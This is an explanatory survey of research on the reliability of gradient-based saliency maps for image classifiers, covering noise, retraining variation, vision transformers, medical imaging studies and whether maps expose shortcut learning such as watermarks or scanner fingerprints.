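Pathologists dye tissue before examining it, and the shade varies between laboratories. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, warn that gradient-based maps are sensitive to the stain, the scanner and the institution. A paler stain resembles the constant shift in Kindermans and colleagues' experiment, except that nobody adjusts the network's biases to compensate, so the prediction may change too. Gradient times input can change even if the gradient doesn't. To compare maps from two laboratories, readers therefore need to know how the predictions changed and what a value of zero represents in the images.

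### Noise that moves scores sideways

SmoothGrad averages the maps from noisy copies of an image, which works well if noise makes the score at each pixel randomly too high or too low. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues argue in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) that noise also moves scores to other places, and that averaging then blurs the map.

Max pooling is one reason a saliency map changes when the image does. Suppose a pooling window contains responses of 0.50 and 0.48 and receives a gradient of 4. Without noise, the whole gradient goes to the 0.50. If each response has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the 0.48 becomes the larger response in about 39% of noisy copies. Averaging the gradients over the copies then gives the two positions about 2.4 and 1.6. In the last convolutional block of VGG-16, neighbouring cells are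 16 pixels apart in the image, so a change in which response is larger can move the gradient noticeably.

ReLUs add to the effect because noise can activate units that were off. A unit with an input of −0.05 blocks the gradient in the original image, but with noise of standard deviation 0.1 it lets the gradient through in about 31% of copies. The average map therefore includes paths that were blocked in the original image.

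Averaging more copies doesn't remove this blur. If a peak of height 1 appears equally often at pixels 9, 10 and 11, the average approaches one third at each pixel.

WassersteinGrad, a method from Essafouri and colleagues, treats the scores in each map like a pile of sand. It looks for the pile that takes the least total work to rearrange into the piles from all the noisy copies, where work grows with the square of the distance the sand moves. For the peaks at 9, 10 and 11, the result is a single peak at 10. This makes sense when the scores move only slightly, but it could mislead in photographs. If half the copies highlight a cat's left ear and half its right ear, the method would highlight the forehead between them.

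The measurements come from a weather-forecasting network that combines convolutions with attention layers, which let distant parts of the input influence each other. The researchers used gradients to map how the rain forecast around Paris depended on high-altitude wind. Noise that increased the forecast error by less than 1% moved the centre of the gradient map by an average of 10 to 15 km, or four to six grid cells. Image classifiers with ReLUs and max pooling should show the same kind of movement, but these results don't indicate how large it would be.

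WassersteinGrad was much more stable than SmoothGrad but hardly more faithful. For one-hour forecasts, it scored about 21 times better on a measure of changes in the map's spatial pattern. For five-hour forecasts, its faithfulness score was 0.762, compared with 0.757 for SmoothGrad, a difference smaller than the standard errors. Even this small lead is doubtful because the faithfulness test was ROAD, and Song and colleagues had found that blurring a map usually improves its ROAD score.

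### Whether maps and predictions change together

In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) measured whether saliency maps change when predictions do. They tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, on 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 brain MRI images.

Researchers tested sensitivity by altering images so that the prediction changed but the map stayed similar, and robustness by altering them so that the map changed but the prediction stayed similar. *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (2023), a summary of the study, defines PSC as the correlation between the size of the change in the prediction and the size of the change in the map. A value of 1 means the two rise and fall together.

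On the chest X-rays, the best method reached only 0.25 for sensitivity and 0.12 for robustness. The researchers also reduced a commercial prototype's AUROC by 8.6% without affecting the saliency map, even though they had no access to the prototype's internal workings. Two radiologists looked at 270 pairs of X-rays and correctly identified the altered images less than 44.8% of the time.

These results are worrying for anyone who uses a map to check a diagnosis, because an invisible change to the image can alter the diagnosis while the map still looks the same. But the researchers designed the alterations to separate the map from the prediction, so a low correlation is partly a result of that design and doesn't show how maps behave under ordinary variation.

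A perfectly correct map can also have no correlation with the prediction. Consider a classifier with the logit

$$3x_1 + x_2 - 2$$

that predicts disease when the logit is above zero. With $x_2$ at 0.5, raising $x_1$ from 0.4 to 0.6 moves the logit from −0.3 to 0.3 and the probability of disease from 43% to 57%. The prediction flips, but the gradient is (3, 1) both times. The gradient map is right about the effect of each pixel, although it gives no warning that the diagnosis has changed.

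### When an unstable map is faithful

Ghorbani and colleagues say that their attacks don't break the saliency methods. After an attack, the input gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at a slightly different image, and the network's sensitivity changes abruptly between the two images. In the example with the maximum function, the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both exact.

Stability alone is easy to achieve. A program that draws the same red circle in the middle of every image is perfectly stable, but its output contains no information about the network. An edge detector is a less extreme example, since its maps would also stay nearly the same after many small changes to the image. *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer* sensibly recommends measuring faithfulness and stability separately.

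Stability measures can also favour blurred maps. If a line one pixel wide moves sideways by one pixel, it no longer overlaps its old position, while a broad smudge that moves the same distance still overlaps most of its old position. Myana and colleagues similarly argue that a map with sharp object boundaries may compress less well than a blurred one without being noisier.

Instability is evidence of unfaithfulness only if what the map is supposed to measure has stayed the same. An unchanged prediction doesn't guarantee this, because the gradient can change while the output stays constant. Someone who wants to know what would happen if part of the image were missing needs to measure the effect of removing it. At (0.505, 0.495), replacing $x_1$ with zero lowers the maximum by 0.01, and replacing $x_2$ with zero has no effect. After the two values are swapped, these effects are 0 and 0.01.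 Each effect has changed by only 0.01, although the gradient has changed from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

An engineer can make the same comparison with a real image. When the map moves from the truck to the cloud, they can cover each of them in both the original and the altered photograph, using the same fill. Suppose covering the truck lowers the probability of "trailer truck" from 0.9 to 0.2 in both versions, while covering the cloud lowers it only to 0.88. The network then still depends mainly on the truck, so the new map is misleading even if its gradients are correct. If covering the cloud instead has a large effect in the altered photograph, the alteration has changed what the network depends on, and the new map correctly reflects that change.

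## How maps change with the training run and the architecture

Retraining a network can also change the map for the same image and attribution method. Training starts from random weights and uses the training images in random order, so two runs of the same program on the same data produce different networks. Their accuracy is usually almost equal, but their maps can differ a lot.

### Thirty networks and one photograph

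In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) compared maps from 30 networks that differed only in their random initial weights and the order of the training images. They did this for three CNN architectures and two datasets. The 30 ResNet18 networks trained on Imagenette, a dataset of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, reached between 87.4% and 89.1% accuracy.

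For each photograph, they calculated the mean map $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of every pixel's score across the 30 networks. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the overall size of the two:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu\rVert}{\lVert \sigma\rVert}$$

Suppose two networks give a two-pixel image the maps (3, 0) and (1, 2). The mean map is (2, 1), with a size of 2.24. The standard deviation map is (1, 1), with a size of 1.41. Dividing the first size by the second gives a ratio of 1.58.

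The ratio also determines how much of a typical map the networks share. The average squared size of the maps is the squared size of their mean plus their variance, so the mean accounts for a fraction $\mathrm{SNR}^2/(1+\mathrm{SNR}^2)$ of it. The last column gives this fraction for ResNet18.

| Method (Imagenette) | VGG19 | ResNet101 | ResNet18 | Share in common, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.418 | 0.327 | 0.386 | 13% |
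| Input gradient | 0.585 | 0.444 | 0.589 | 26% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.978 | 0.587 | 0.650 | 30% |
| SmoothGrad, applied to integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.470 | 0.681 | 32% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.725 | 0.577 | 0.695 | 33% |
| LIME | 0.919 | 0.982 | 0.997 | 50% |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.748 | 1.253 | 1.171 | 58% |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.370 | 3.171 | 2.363 | 85% |

For most methods, therefore, more of a single network's map is specific to that network than is shared with the other 29. The differences extend beyond fine speckle. In one photograph of a golf ball, the maps of individual networks highlighted areas that hardly overlapped, although Woerl and colleagues picked this and other examples by hand because the maps varied so much.

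Grad-CAM's lead is probably smaller than it looks. Its final ReLU removes negative scores, so even unrelated maps share a positive average. Maps of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a ratio of 1.73, compared with near 0 for random numbers centred on zero. The low ratios are also slightly inflated, because 30 maps of noise centred on zero would still give about 0.18.

### Random starts, batch order and network design

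Woerl and colleagues also trained ResNet18 networks from the same initial weights, so that only the randomness during training differed. The ratio rose from 0.694 with different initial weights to 0.830 with the same ones, and the variance fell from 67% to 59% of the maps' squared size. Fixing the initial weights therefore removed only about an eighth of the variance, if those weights were typical. "Initialisation noise" is a slightly misleading name, since most of the noise seems to arise during training.

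Several other changes made little difference. A slower, more traditional training procedure gave a ratio of 0.79, and a different normalisation method gave 0.702. The VGG19 networks for Imagenette used the smooth softplus function instead of ReLUs, and their maps varied about as much as the other networks' maps. Using a smooth activation function can protect a map against tiny changes to the image, but it does not make the maps from separately trained networks agree.

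Depth, width and nonlinearity had clearer effects. Woerl and colleagues trained 20 small networks for each of many designs on Fashion MNIST, with one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters per layer. Wider networks had more repeatable gradients, and the ratio grew roughly with the square root of the width, as it would if the network averaged many independent paths. Deeper networks had less repeatable gradients. This matches the pattern in untrained networks, where gradients vary more erratically between inputs as depth increases. Adding ReLUs or max pooling lowered the ratio sharply.

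Top-layer Grad-CAM doesn't follow this pattern on Imagenette, where the deep ResNet101 had the highest ratio. Grad-CAM's backward pass stops at the last convolutional layer, so it doesn't go through the many layers below.

### How two correct maps can disagree

Variation between networks doesn't prove that any of the maps is wrong. Woerl and colleagues stress this themselves. When two pixels are equal in every training image, a dishonest developer can choose which one the map highlights, and in ordinary training the random start makes that choice. Let the logit be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Suppose training stops when the weights add up to 2:

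| | Starting weights | Added by training | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | (0.9, −0.3) | 0.7 each | (1.6, 0.4) |
| Second run | (−0.5, 0.7) | 0.9 each | (0.4, 1.6) |

The gradient maps of the two networks rank the two pixels in opposite orders, and each map is right for its own network. If both pixels have the value 1, blacking out the first lowers the first network's logit by 1.6 and the second network's by 0.4.

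Real networks can differ in many more ways. One might recognise a dog mainly by its ears and another by its coat, so a faithful method should produce different maps for them. Woerl and colleagues suggest that SHAP may have the lowest ratio partly because it responds specifically to the features each network uses. If so, low repeatability would count in its favour, but the ratio alone can't distinguish this sensitivity from errors in SHAP's approximation.

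### Averaging maps over networks

In the two-pixel example, the two maps average to (1, 1). Unlike either map alone, this average correctly shows that the pixels are equally good predictors.

When the differences between networks are independent, averaging $n$ maps reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Averaging maps from 30 networks would then raise the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5-fold, from 0.589 to about 3.2 for ResNet18's input gradients and from 0.386 to about 2.1 for SHAP. Four networks are enough to double it. Training the networks takes much longer than computing the maps.

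Woerl and colleagues also used averaged gradients to generate artificial images, which a program adjusts to maximize the logit for a class. Images made with gradients averaged over 20 networks often looked cleaner and showed more complete features of the class than images made with one network.

Averaging the input gradients of the 30 networks gives the exact gradient of a combined classifier whose logit is the average of the individual logits. A hospital or company that runs this combined classifier can use the averaged map directly. If it runs only one of the 30 networks, the averaged map explains a different classifier from the one in use.

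### Why adversarial training gives cleaner gradients

Adversarial training changes which features a network learns to use. Before each update, the program alters the training images to raise the error as much as possible, changing each pixel by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. It then adjusts the weights to classify the altered images correctly.

Take a logit $w^{T}x$ that should be positive. The worst alteration moves every pixel against its weight and lowers the logit by

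$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

A pixel is therefore worth using only if it contributes more to the right answer, per unit of weight, than the attacker can take away. Suppose one pixel on the object contributes 0.2 on average and 400 background pixels contribute 0.01 each, all with a weight of 1. Together they give a logit of 4.2, so using the background helps in ordinary training. An attack with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ lowers this logit by 12.03, to about −7.8. If a classifier uses only the object pixel, the attack lowers its logit from 0.2 to 0.17, and its answer is still right. Its gradient map has one bright pixel instead of 401 equally bright ones.

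In a deep network, the same calculation holds approximately for small alterations if the gradient replaces the weights. Adversarial training therefore discourages large gradients unless they improve classification enough to outweigh the loss they add under adversarial alterations. This would explain why the largest gradients reliably marked the more useful pixels in Shah and colleagues' adversarially trained networks.

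The cleaner map describes a different network. In the example, adversarial training makes the network stop using the background pixels, which supplied 4.0 of the original 4.2. It also wouldn't resolve the disagreement over the two matching pixels, because the weights (1.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 1.6) have the same sum and are therefore equally vulnerable to attack.

### Which designs have more accurate maps

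Repeatable maps are not necessarily correct. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, compared how correct maps are for different architectures. They divided each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches, deleted one at a time and recorded how far the correct class's logit fell. They added up the attributions in each patch and calculated the rank correlation between these totals and the measured drops. A score of 1 means the map ranks the patches in the same order as the drops.

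Before the test, each network was fine-tuned on images, half of which were missing one random patch, so that missing patches would not be unusual inputs. This hardly changed accuracy, which rose from 76.12% to 76.92% for ResNet-50. Rank correlation ignores the scale of the outputs, so a network doesn't score better just because it is more confident.

| Network and method | Score |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, integrated gradients smoothed with SmoothGrad | 0.049 |
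| ResNet-50, input gradient | 0.127 |
| ResNet-50, RISE | 0.131 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.236 |
| ResNet-50, integrated gradients with the best baseline | 0.255 |
| B-cos ResNet-50, built-in explanation | 0.314 |
| BagNet-33, built-in explanation | 0.797 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 scores low even though the task is only to rank 16 large patches. B-cos networks, whose layers push the weights to align with the input, do somewhat better. BagNet does far better, but the test suits it unusually well because it classifies small patches separately and averages the results. Deleting a patch therefore removes roughly what the map assigns to it. In an ordinary network, the effect of one patch depends on the others, and a map with a single score per patch can't fully represent that.

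With the same test, Hesse and colleagues found that most methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50 and lower on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Scores fell steadily as the ResNets got deeper, from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152. Removing batch normalisation raised the scores, and removing the bias terms as well raised nearly all of them further. Maps of logits scored higher than maps of probabilities, but the test measures drops in the logit, which favours logit maps. The networks with the best maps tended to classify less accurately.

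Greater width made gradients more repeatable in Woerl and colleagues' small networks, but in the other study almost all methods scored lower on a ResNet-50 with wider layers. Both results would make sense if a wide network spreads its evidence over many paths. The average over those paths would vary little between training runs, but the effect of deleting one patch would be harder to predict.

Hesse and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning of ResNet-50 with five random seeds and got almost identical scores. All five runs began with the same trained weights, so the scores are not evidence that independently trained networks have similar maps.

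### Vision transformers

A vision transformer turns patches into tokens by multiplying the pixels of every patch by the same learned weights. During backpropagation, the gradient passes through those weights again. If neighbouring tokens have similar gradients, the same pattern of light and dark appears in each patch, and the map shows a grid. Strided convolutions produce checkerboards for a similar reason, but the squares in a vision transformer's grid are usually 16 pixels wide.

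Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, trace another artefact to attention, which mixes the tokens using weights that themselves depend on the image. A layer of this kind computes $L(x)\,x$, and by the product rule its derivative has two parts:

$$L(x) + L'(x)\,x$$

The first part is the transformation the layer applies to this image. The second part measures how that transformation would change if the image changed slightly, and it can be much larger. For example, if $L(x) = 0.5 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ and $x = 1$, the first part is 0.51 and the second is 5.6.

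DAVE drops the second part at every layer. It then repeats the calculation for slightly shifted, rotated and noisy copies of the image, moves each result back into place and averages them. Features of the object line up again, but a grid tied to the patch borders doesn't, so it fades. Finally, DAVE multiplies the result by the image. Wróbel and colleagues report more stable and more precise maps than those from earlier methods. Some of the stability comes from the averaging itself, which makes a map less sensitive to small shifts and rotations. Because DAVE drops the second part, it can miss a patch that matters only because it directs attention towards other patches.

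Saliency methods that work well on CNNs don't always work on transformers. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on a ResNet-50 and seven newer networks, most of them transformers, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Among other things, they measured the share of a map's total score that falls inside the object's outline, which would be 0.18 for a random map.

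| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT, which uses a "linear" form of attention that needs less compute. Nishankar and colleagues found that EfficientViT's final features vary only about half as much from place to place as those of Swin-B, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows. A cell in EfficientViT's last layer may therefore hold information about an object elsewhere in the photograph. In that case, the cell could matter to the output, but it would be a mistake to draw its score over the background at the cell's position.

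Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each position separately, became unstable on ViT-B/16. Its weights involve dividing by a number that can come close to zero. In a rerun on 100 images, tiny changes to the image changed its maps by a median of 2.0 on the researchers' scale, and by 523 in the worst case. On the ResNet-50, the average change was 0.19.

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods separately for each network, using a simpler measure of whether the brightest pixel falls in a box around the object. The networks' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.35. Hesse and colleagues found fairly stable rankings across their three architectures, but they measured the effects of deletion rather than agreement with objects, and they included no network with linear attention.

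The newer benchmark's deletion test couldn't distinguish the methods. Each trial changed only 224 of about 50,000 pixels, and the researchers had discarded the signs of the scores, a step that halved the best method's score in Hesse and colleagues' test, from 0.255 to 0.125. The benchmark also has only one trained network per design, and the designs range from 9 million to 88 million parameters, so some of the differences between designs could come from size or the training run.

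### Repeated training on medical images

Doctors usually see saliency maps from one trained network. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested how the maps change when the network is retrained or a different architecture is used. They used two sets of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and one for pneumonia. On each set, they trained Inception v3 twice and DenseNet-121 once. The three networks performed similarly on each task, with AUROCs of 0.889 to 0.909 for pneumothorax and 0.927 to 0.940 for pneumonia.

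The study compared the maps using SSIM, which is 1 for identical images. Of eight methods, XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over whole regions of the image, was the most repeatable and SmoothGrad the least. The last two columns give comparisons from the study's weight-randomisation test to help interpret the SSIM values.

| Method and disease | Two training runs | Two architectures | Trained and random weights | Two different X-rays, same network |
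|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI, pneumothorax | 0.643 | 0.487 | 0.814 | 0.631 |
| XRAI, pneumonia | 0.836 | 0.754 | 0.723 | 0.646 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumothorax | 0.176 | above 0.176 | 0.565 | 0.314 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumonia | 0.270 | 0.184 | 0.253 | 0.315 |

For pneumothorax, XRAI's maps of the same X-ray from two trained networks were hardly more alike than its maps of two different patients from one network, and less alike than its maps from a trained network and a random one. Arun and colleagues count XRAI as repeatable here because its score is above 0.5, but that threshold seems much too lenient. Only XRAI's pneumonia maps agree between training runs clearly more than these comparisons would suggest. SmoothGrad's maps from two training runs were less alike than its maps of different patients.

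To set an upper benchmark, Arun and colleagues trained networks directly on the outlines or boxes that radiologists had drawn. The outputs of two such networks had an SSIM of 0.976 for pneumothorax and 0.802 for pneumonia. Large blank areas probably raise the pneumothorax figure, because a collapsed lung takes up little of the image.

The study has only one pair of training runs per disease, and both runs started from the same ImageNet weights. Networks with fully independent starting weights might differ more. The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. An earlier short paper, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), used rank correlation and found that Grad-CAM's maps were the most similar across the two architectures.

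*Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) repeated the design with X-rays of arms and hands, the same two architectures and six methods. It measured the overlap between highlighted areas on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The overlap between training runs ranged from 0.427 for SmoothGrad to 0.551 for integrated gradients, and the overlap between architectures ranged from 0.250 for SmoothGrad to 0.502 for XRAI. The average overlap among radiologists was 0.613, and the best methods came fairly close to it.

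In this study, XRAI passed the weight-randomisation test that it had failed on chest X-rays. The number of methods that passed rose from three in the researchers' conference abstract, *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms* (2023), to five in their journal article. A pass or fail is therefore hard to interpret without the details of the test.

*Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (Wollek, Graf and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of making saliency maps for vision transformers: Grad-CAM and a method that combines attention weights and gradients from all layers. On 1,000 X-rays, the structural similarity (SSIM) between maps from different training runs was 0.57 for the attention-based method and 0.12 for Grad-CAM. Between maps from two different transformers, it was 0.47 and 0.08. The attention-based maps also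 did better when the researchers removed the highlighted patches, so their stability doesn't seem to come from insensitivity to the network. On some images, both methods highlighted the chest tube used to treat a collapsed lung instead of the lung itself.

### Claims about the network and claims about the data

A hospital that wants to know why its classifier flagged a patient needs a faithful map of that classifier, even if maps of other networks disagree, because those networks didn't make the prediction. Averaging maps across networks could hide the reason. If 3 out of 30 networks rely on the chest tube and the hospital uses one of the three, the average map would show the tube at about a tenth of its strength.

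A scientist who wants to learn about the disease has the opposite problem. Woerl and colleagues have this use in mind. Pathologists, for example, might train a network to predict how a tumour will respond to treatment and then look at the maps for clues in the tissue. A single map could lead them to study the wrong feature. In the two-pixel example, the map (1.6, 0.4) makes the first pixel look four times as informative as the second, although the two are identical in the data.

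Averaging saliency maps over many networks removes differences between training runs but keeps whatever the networks have in common. If thirty CNNs all rely more on texture than on shape, their average map will still emphasize texture. Averaging also keeps suppressor variables, which are features that help a classifier subtract noise but are not themselves associated with the label. When good classification requires subtracting that noise, every good classifier uses them. Training several architectures can expose a shared reliance on texture, but detecting a suppressor variable requires checking in the data whether the highlighted feature is associated with the label.

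Agreement across architectures may hold for only one collection of images. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* describes networks that detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. On the researchers' own photographs of glaucoma, the maps from most methods and architectures highlighted the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, where doctors also look. On photographs from other sources, the networks were less accurate and the maps' agreement with doctors disappeared.

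## Whether maps reveal biased classifiers

Several networks can highlight the same region because they all learned the same shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but that people don't want the classifier to use. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can score well on test images from the same source as its training data but fail on images from other sources. Researchers often recommend saliency maps for detecting such classifiers.

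### Doctors, nurses and horses

Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. The network did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on the test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted people's faces and hair, and the network labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same. The retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set.

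A classifier that used only gender would have correctly labeled 85.5% of the original search results, the average of 78% and 93%. The maps alone could not show that the network was using gender, because a network that relied on surgical caps would highlight the same part of the picture. The pattern of errors suggested that it was using gender, and the retraining supported that explanation.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. One was a CNN and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both were very accurate. On a photograph of a horse, layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the CNN. For the Fisher vector classifier, it highlighted the lower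 left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

The researchers then cut out the tag, which made the Fisher vector classifier much less confident about the horse but hardly affected the CNN. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Hair and source tags are easy to identify with a heatmap because they are visible, they occupy one part of the picture, and an investigator who sees them highlighted can guess what is wrong. Both teams also looked at images that contained the feature instead of relying on the map alone.

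### Planted faults

Cases where saliency maps revealed a shortcut don't show how often maps miss one. Measuring that requires classifiers with known faults. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested a wide range of attribution methods on four kinds of planted fault.

To test a shortcut, they trained a CNN to separate birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then labeled 97% of empty skies and forests as the animal paired with that background, so it had certainly learned the backgrounds. The maps did highlight the backgrounds. When the maps were compared with a mask covering exactly the background, 13 of the 15 methods reached a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.44 to 0.70, while VarGrad reached only 0.08. In a looser comparison, which weighted the mask by the method's own map of the empty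 background, every method scored at least 0.78 and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98. Because the scores depend so heavily on the comparison, they are weak evidence of which method is best at finding shortcuts.

The maps were less useful for the other faults. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the maps of mislabelled pictures with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a person would see little difference. This is not surprising, since the wrong label isn't in the picture. When they reset the upper layers' weights, the maps from guided backpropagation and similar methods hardly changed, as in the earlier randomisation tests.

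In the test of the last fault, unfamiliar input, a VGG-16 trained on ordinary photographs was given pictures of clothing. Its input gradient maps had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.57 with those from a network trained on clothing, although the two sets of maps ranked the pixels in unrelated orders. Someone who looked only at the heatmaps could easily have missed that the network had not been trained on this kind of image.

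### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The researchers in the test with birds and dogs knew to look at the background, but an engineer who receives a finished classifier usually doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. They linked one class in each dataset to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

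Each network was tested by adding the signal to images it had assigned to other classes. If it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the class linked to the signal, it counted as biased. If fewer than 10% switched to the linked class for every combination of signal and class, it counted as normal. The table shows the structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps for the hand X-rays and an ideal map that highlights only the signal.

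| Method | Tag, biased network | Tag, normal network | Blurred background, biased network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps highlighted the tag for both the biased network and the normal one, although the normal network didn't use it to choose the class. For the dog photographs, the input gradient matched the tag slightly better in the normal network (0.76) than in the biased one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore not evidence of bias. The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues had a similar result. Shared dark areas probably inflate all these scores, but for both networks alike.

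The blur was much harder to find. Across the three datasets and four methods, the scores for the biased networks ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. (Another table in the same paper lists 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, so the exact values are uncertain. The paper's conclusion is that all the methods struggled with blur.)

The researchers also compared biased and normal networks on images without the shortcut, to imitate an engineer who has never seen it. They argue that similar maps would give no warning of the shortcut. For the hand X-rays with the tag removed, guided backpropagation's maps had an SSIM of 0.75, but the other methods' maps had only 0.35 to 0.39, which is not very similar. Even so, a difference of this size is no sign of a shortcut, because maps from two ordinary training runs can differ at least as much. An engineer also rarely has a normal network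 for comparison.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It compares the explanations that a method produces for biased and unbiased networks, and argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. If the two sets of explanations differ consistently, they must contain some information about the bias, but a person looking at a few heatmaps from one network might not find it.

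To confirm a visible shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps for images that contain it, and for the class that it predicts. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a case where the shortcut was absent from the test image. A network had learned to recognise sheep by a red patch in the training images, and it mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. The Grad-CAM map highlighted the sheep, but nothing in the test image could have shown that the missing patch caused the error.

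A shortcut that always appears in the same place is easier to find. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to recognise cars by a white square in one corner of the image. On images with the square, the map's brightest point was in that corner 96% of the time for gradient maps and 100% for Grad-CAM. On images without it, the figures were 56% and 92%. The textbook favours Grad-CAM for this reason, but adds that such tools work "only if you know to check". Someone who had never seen the square would see an empty corner highlighted and might well think the map was wrong.

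### Shortcuts without a location

Some shortcuts have no particular place in the image. Suppose a classifier's logit is 6, of which a slight yellow cast over the whole photograph supplies 5 and a dog's nose supplies 1. Divide the picture into 49 cells, with the nose in one of them. Each cell's share of the colour cast is

$$\frac{5}{49} \approx 0.10$$

The cell with the nose scores 1.10 and every other cell scores 0.10. These scores are correct and add up to the logit of 6, five-sixths of which comes from the colour cast. But the colour cast's evidence is spread evenly over the picture, while the nose is eleven times as bright as any other cell on the heatmap, so a reader who looks for the brightest spot is misled.

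Occlusion can miss a shortcut that appears throughout an image. If a network can recognise a scanner from the noise in any patch, it can still do so when one region is covered, so every region scores zero.

Blur is also hard to identify from a saliency map because it consists of missing detail, which leaves no object to highlight. Even if a map correctly highlights a blurred background, the reader can't tell whether the network used the blur or the scenery.

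*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares maps of shortcuts in face photographs and chest X-rays. In the face photographs, the maps of a gender shortcut concentrated on features such as the lower part of the face. In the X-rays, the scores were more spread out, which the paper attributes to a more diffuse shortcut.

### Machines that leave a fingerprint

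Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the sound waves that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four machines of the same model and found that each left its own traces in the images, such as noise patterns and streaks from broken sensors. They removed much of the visible difference with a five-step correction, but CNNs could still tell two of the machines apart perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. On 3 × 3 mm patches of tissue, the AUROC was 0.98 with several wavelengths of light and 0.74 with one.

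The researchers then trained CNNs to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the legs, using images of 295 people. In some training sets, they made the disease more common on one machine. With groups of equal size, a correlation of magnitude 0.5 would mean that one machine had scanned three-quarters of the patients and a quarter of the healthy people. A classifier trained on such data did well when the test set had the same imbalance, but its AUROC fell steadily as the test set's imbalance weakened or reversed. Its accuracy differed between the two machines by 50 percentage points for healthy people and 31 points for patients. For a classifier trained without the imbalance, the differences were 7 and 13 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

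The researchers used saliency maps as supporting evidence. They averaged HiResCAM maps over a balanced test set and compared each classifier's average with that of the classifier trained without the imbalance. That classifier's maps centred on tissue where one would expect signs of disease. As the imbalance grew, the highlighted area moved towards noisy deep tissue and the region above the skin. When machine and disease matched perfectly, the maps showed an arc that resembled a known noise pattern, which suggested that the corrections had not removed all of that noise.

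A doctor with one patient's map could not have made this comparison, because it required an unbiased classifier, a whole test set and knowledge of the noise pattern. The highlighted areas also do not show every place where the fingerprint can be found, since small patches of tissue were enough to identify the machine.

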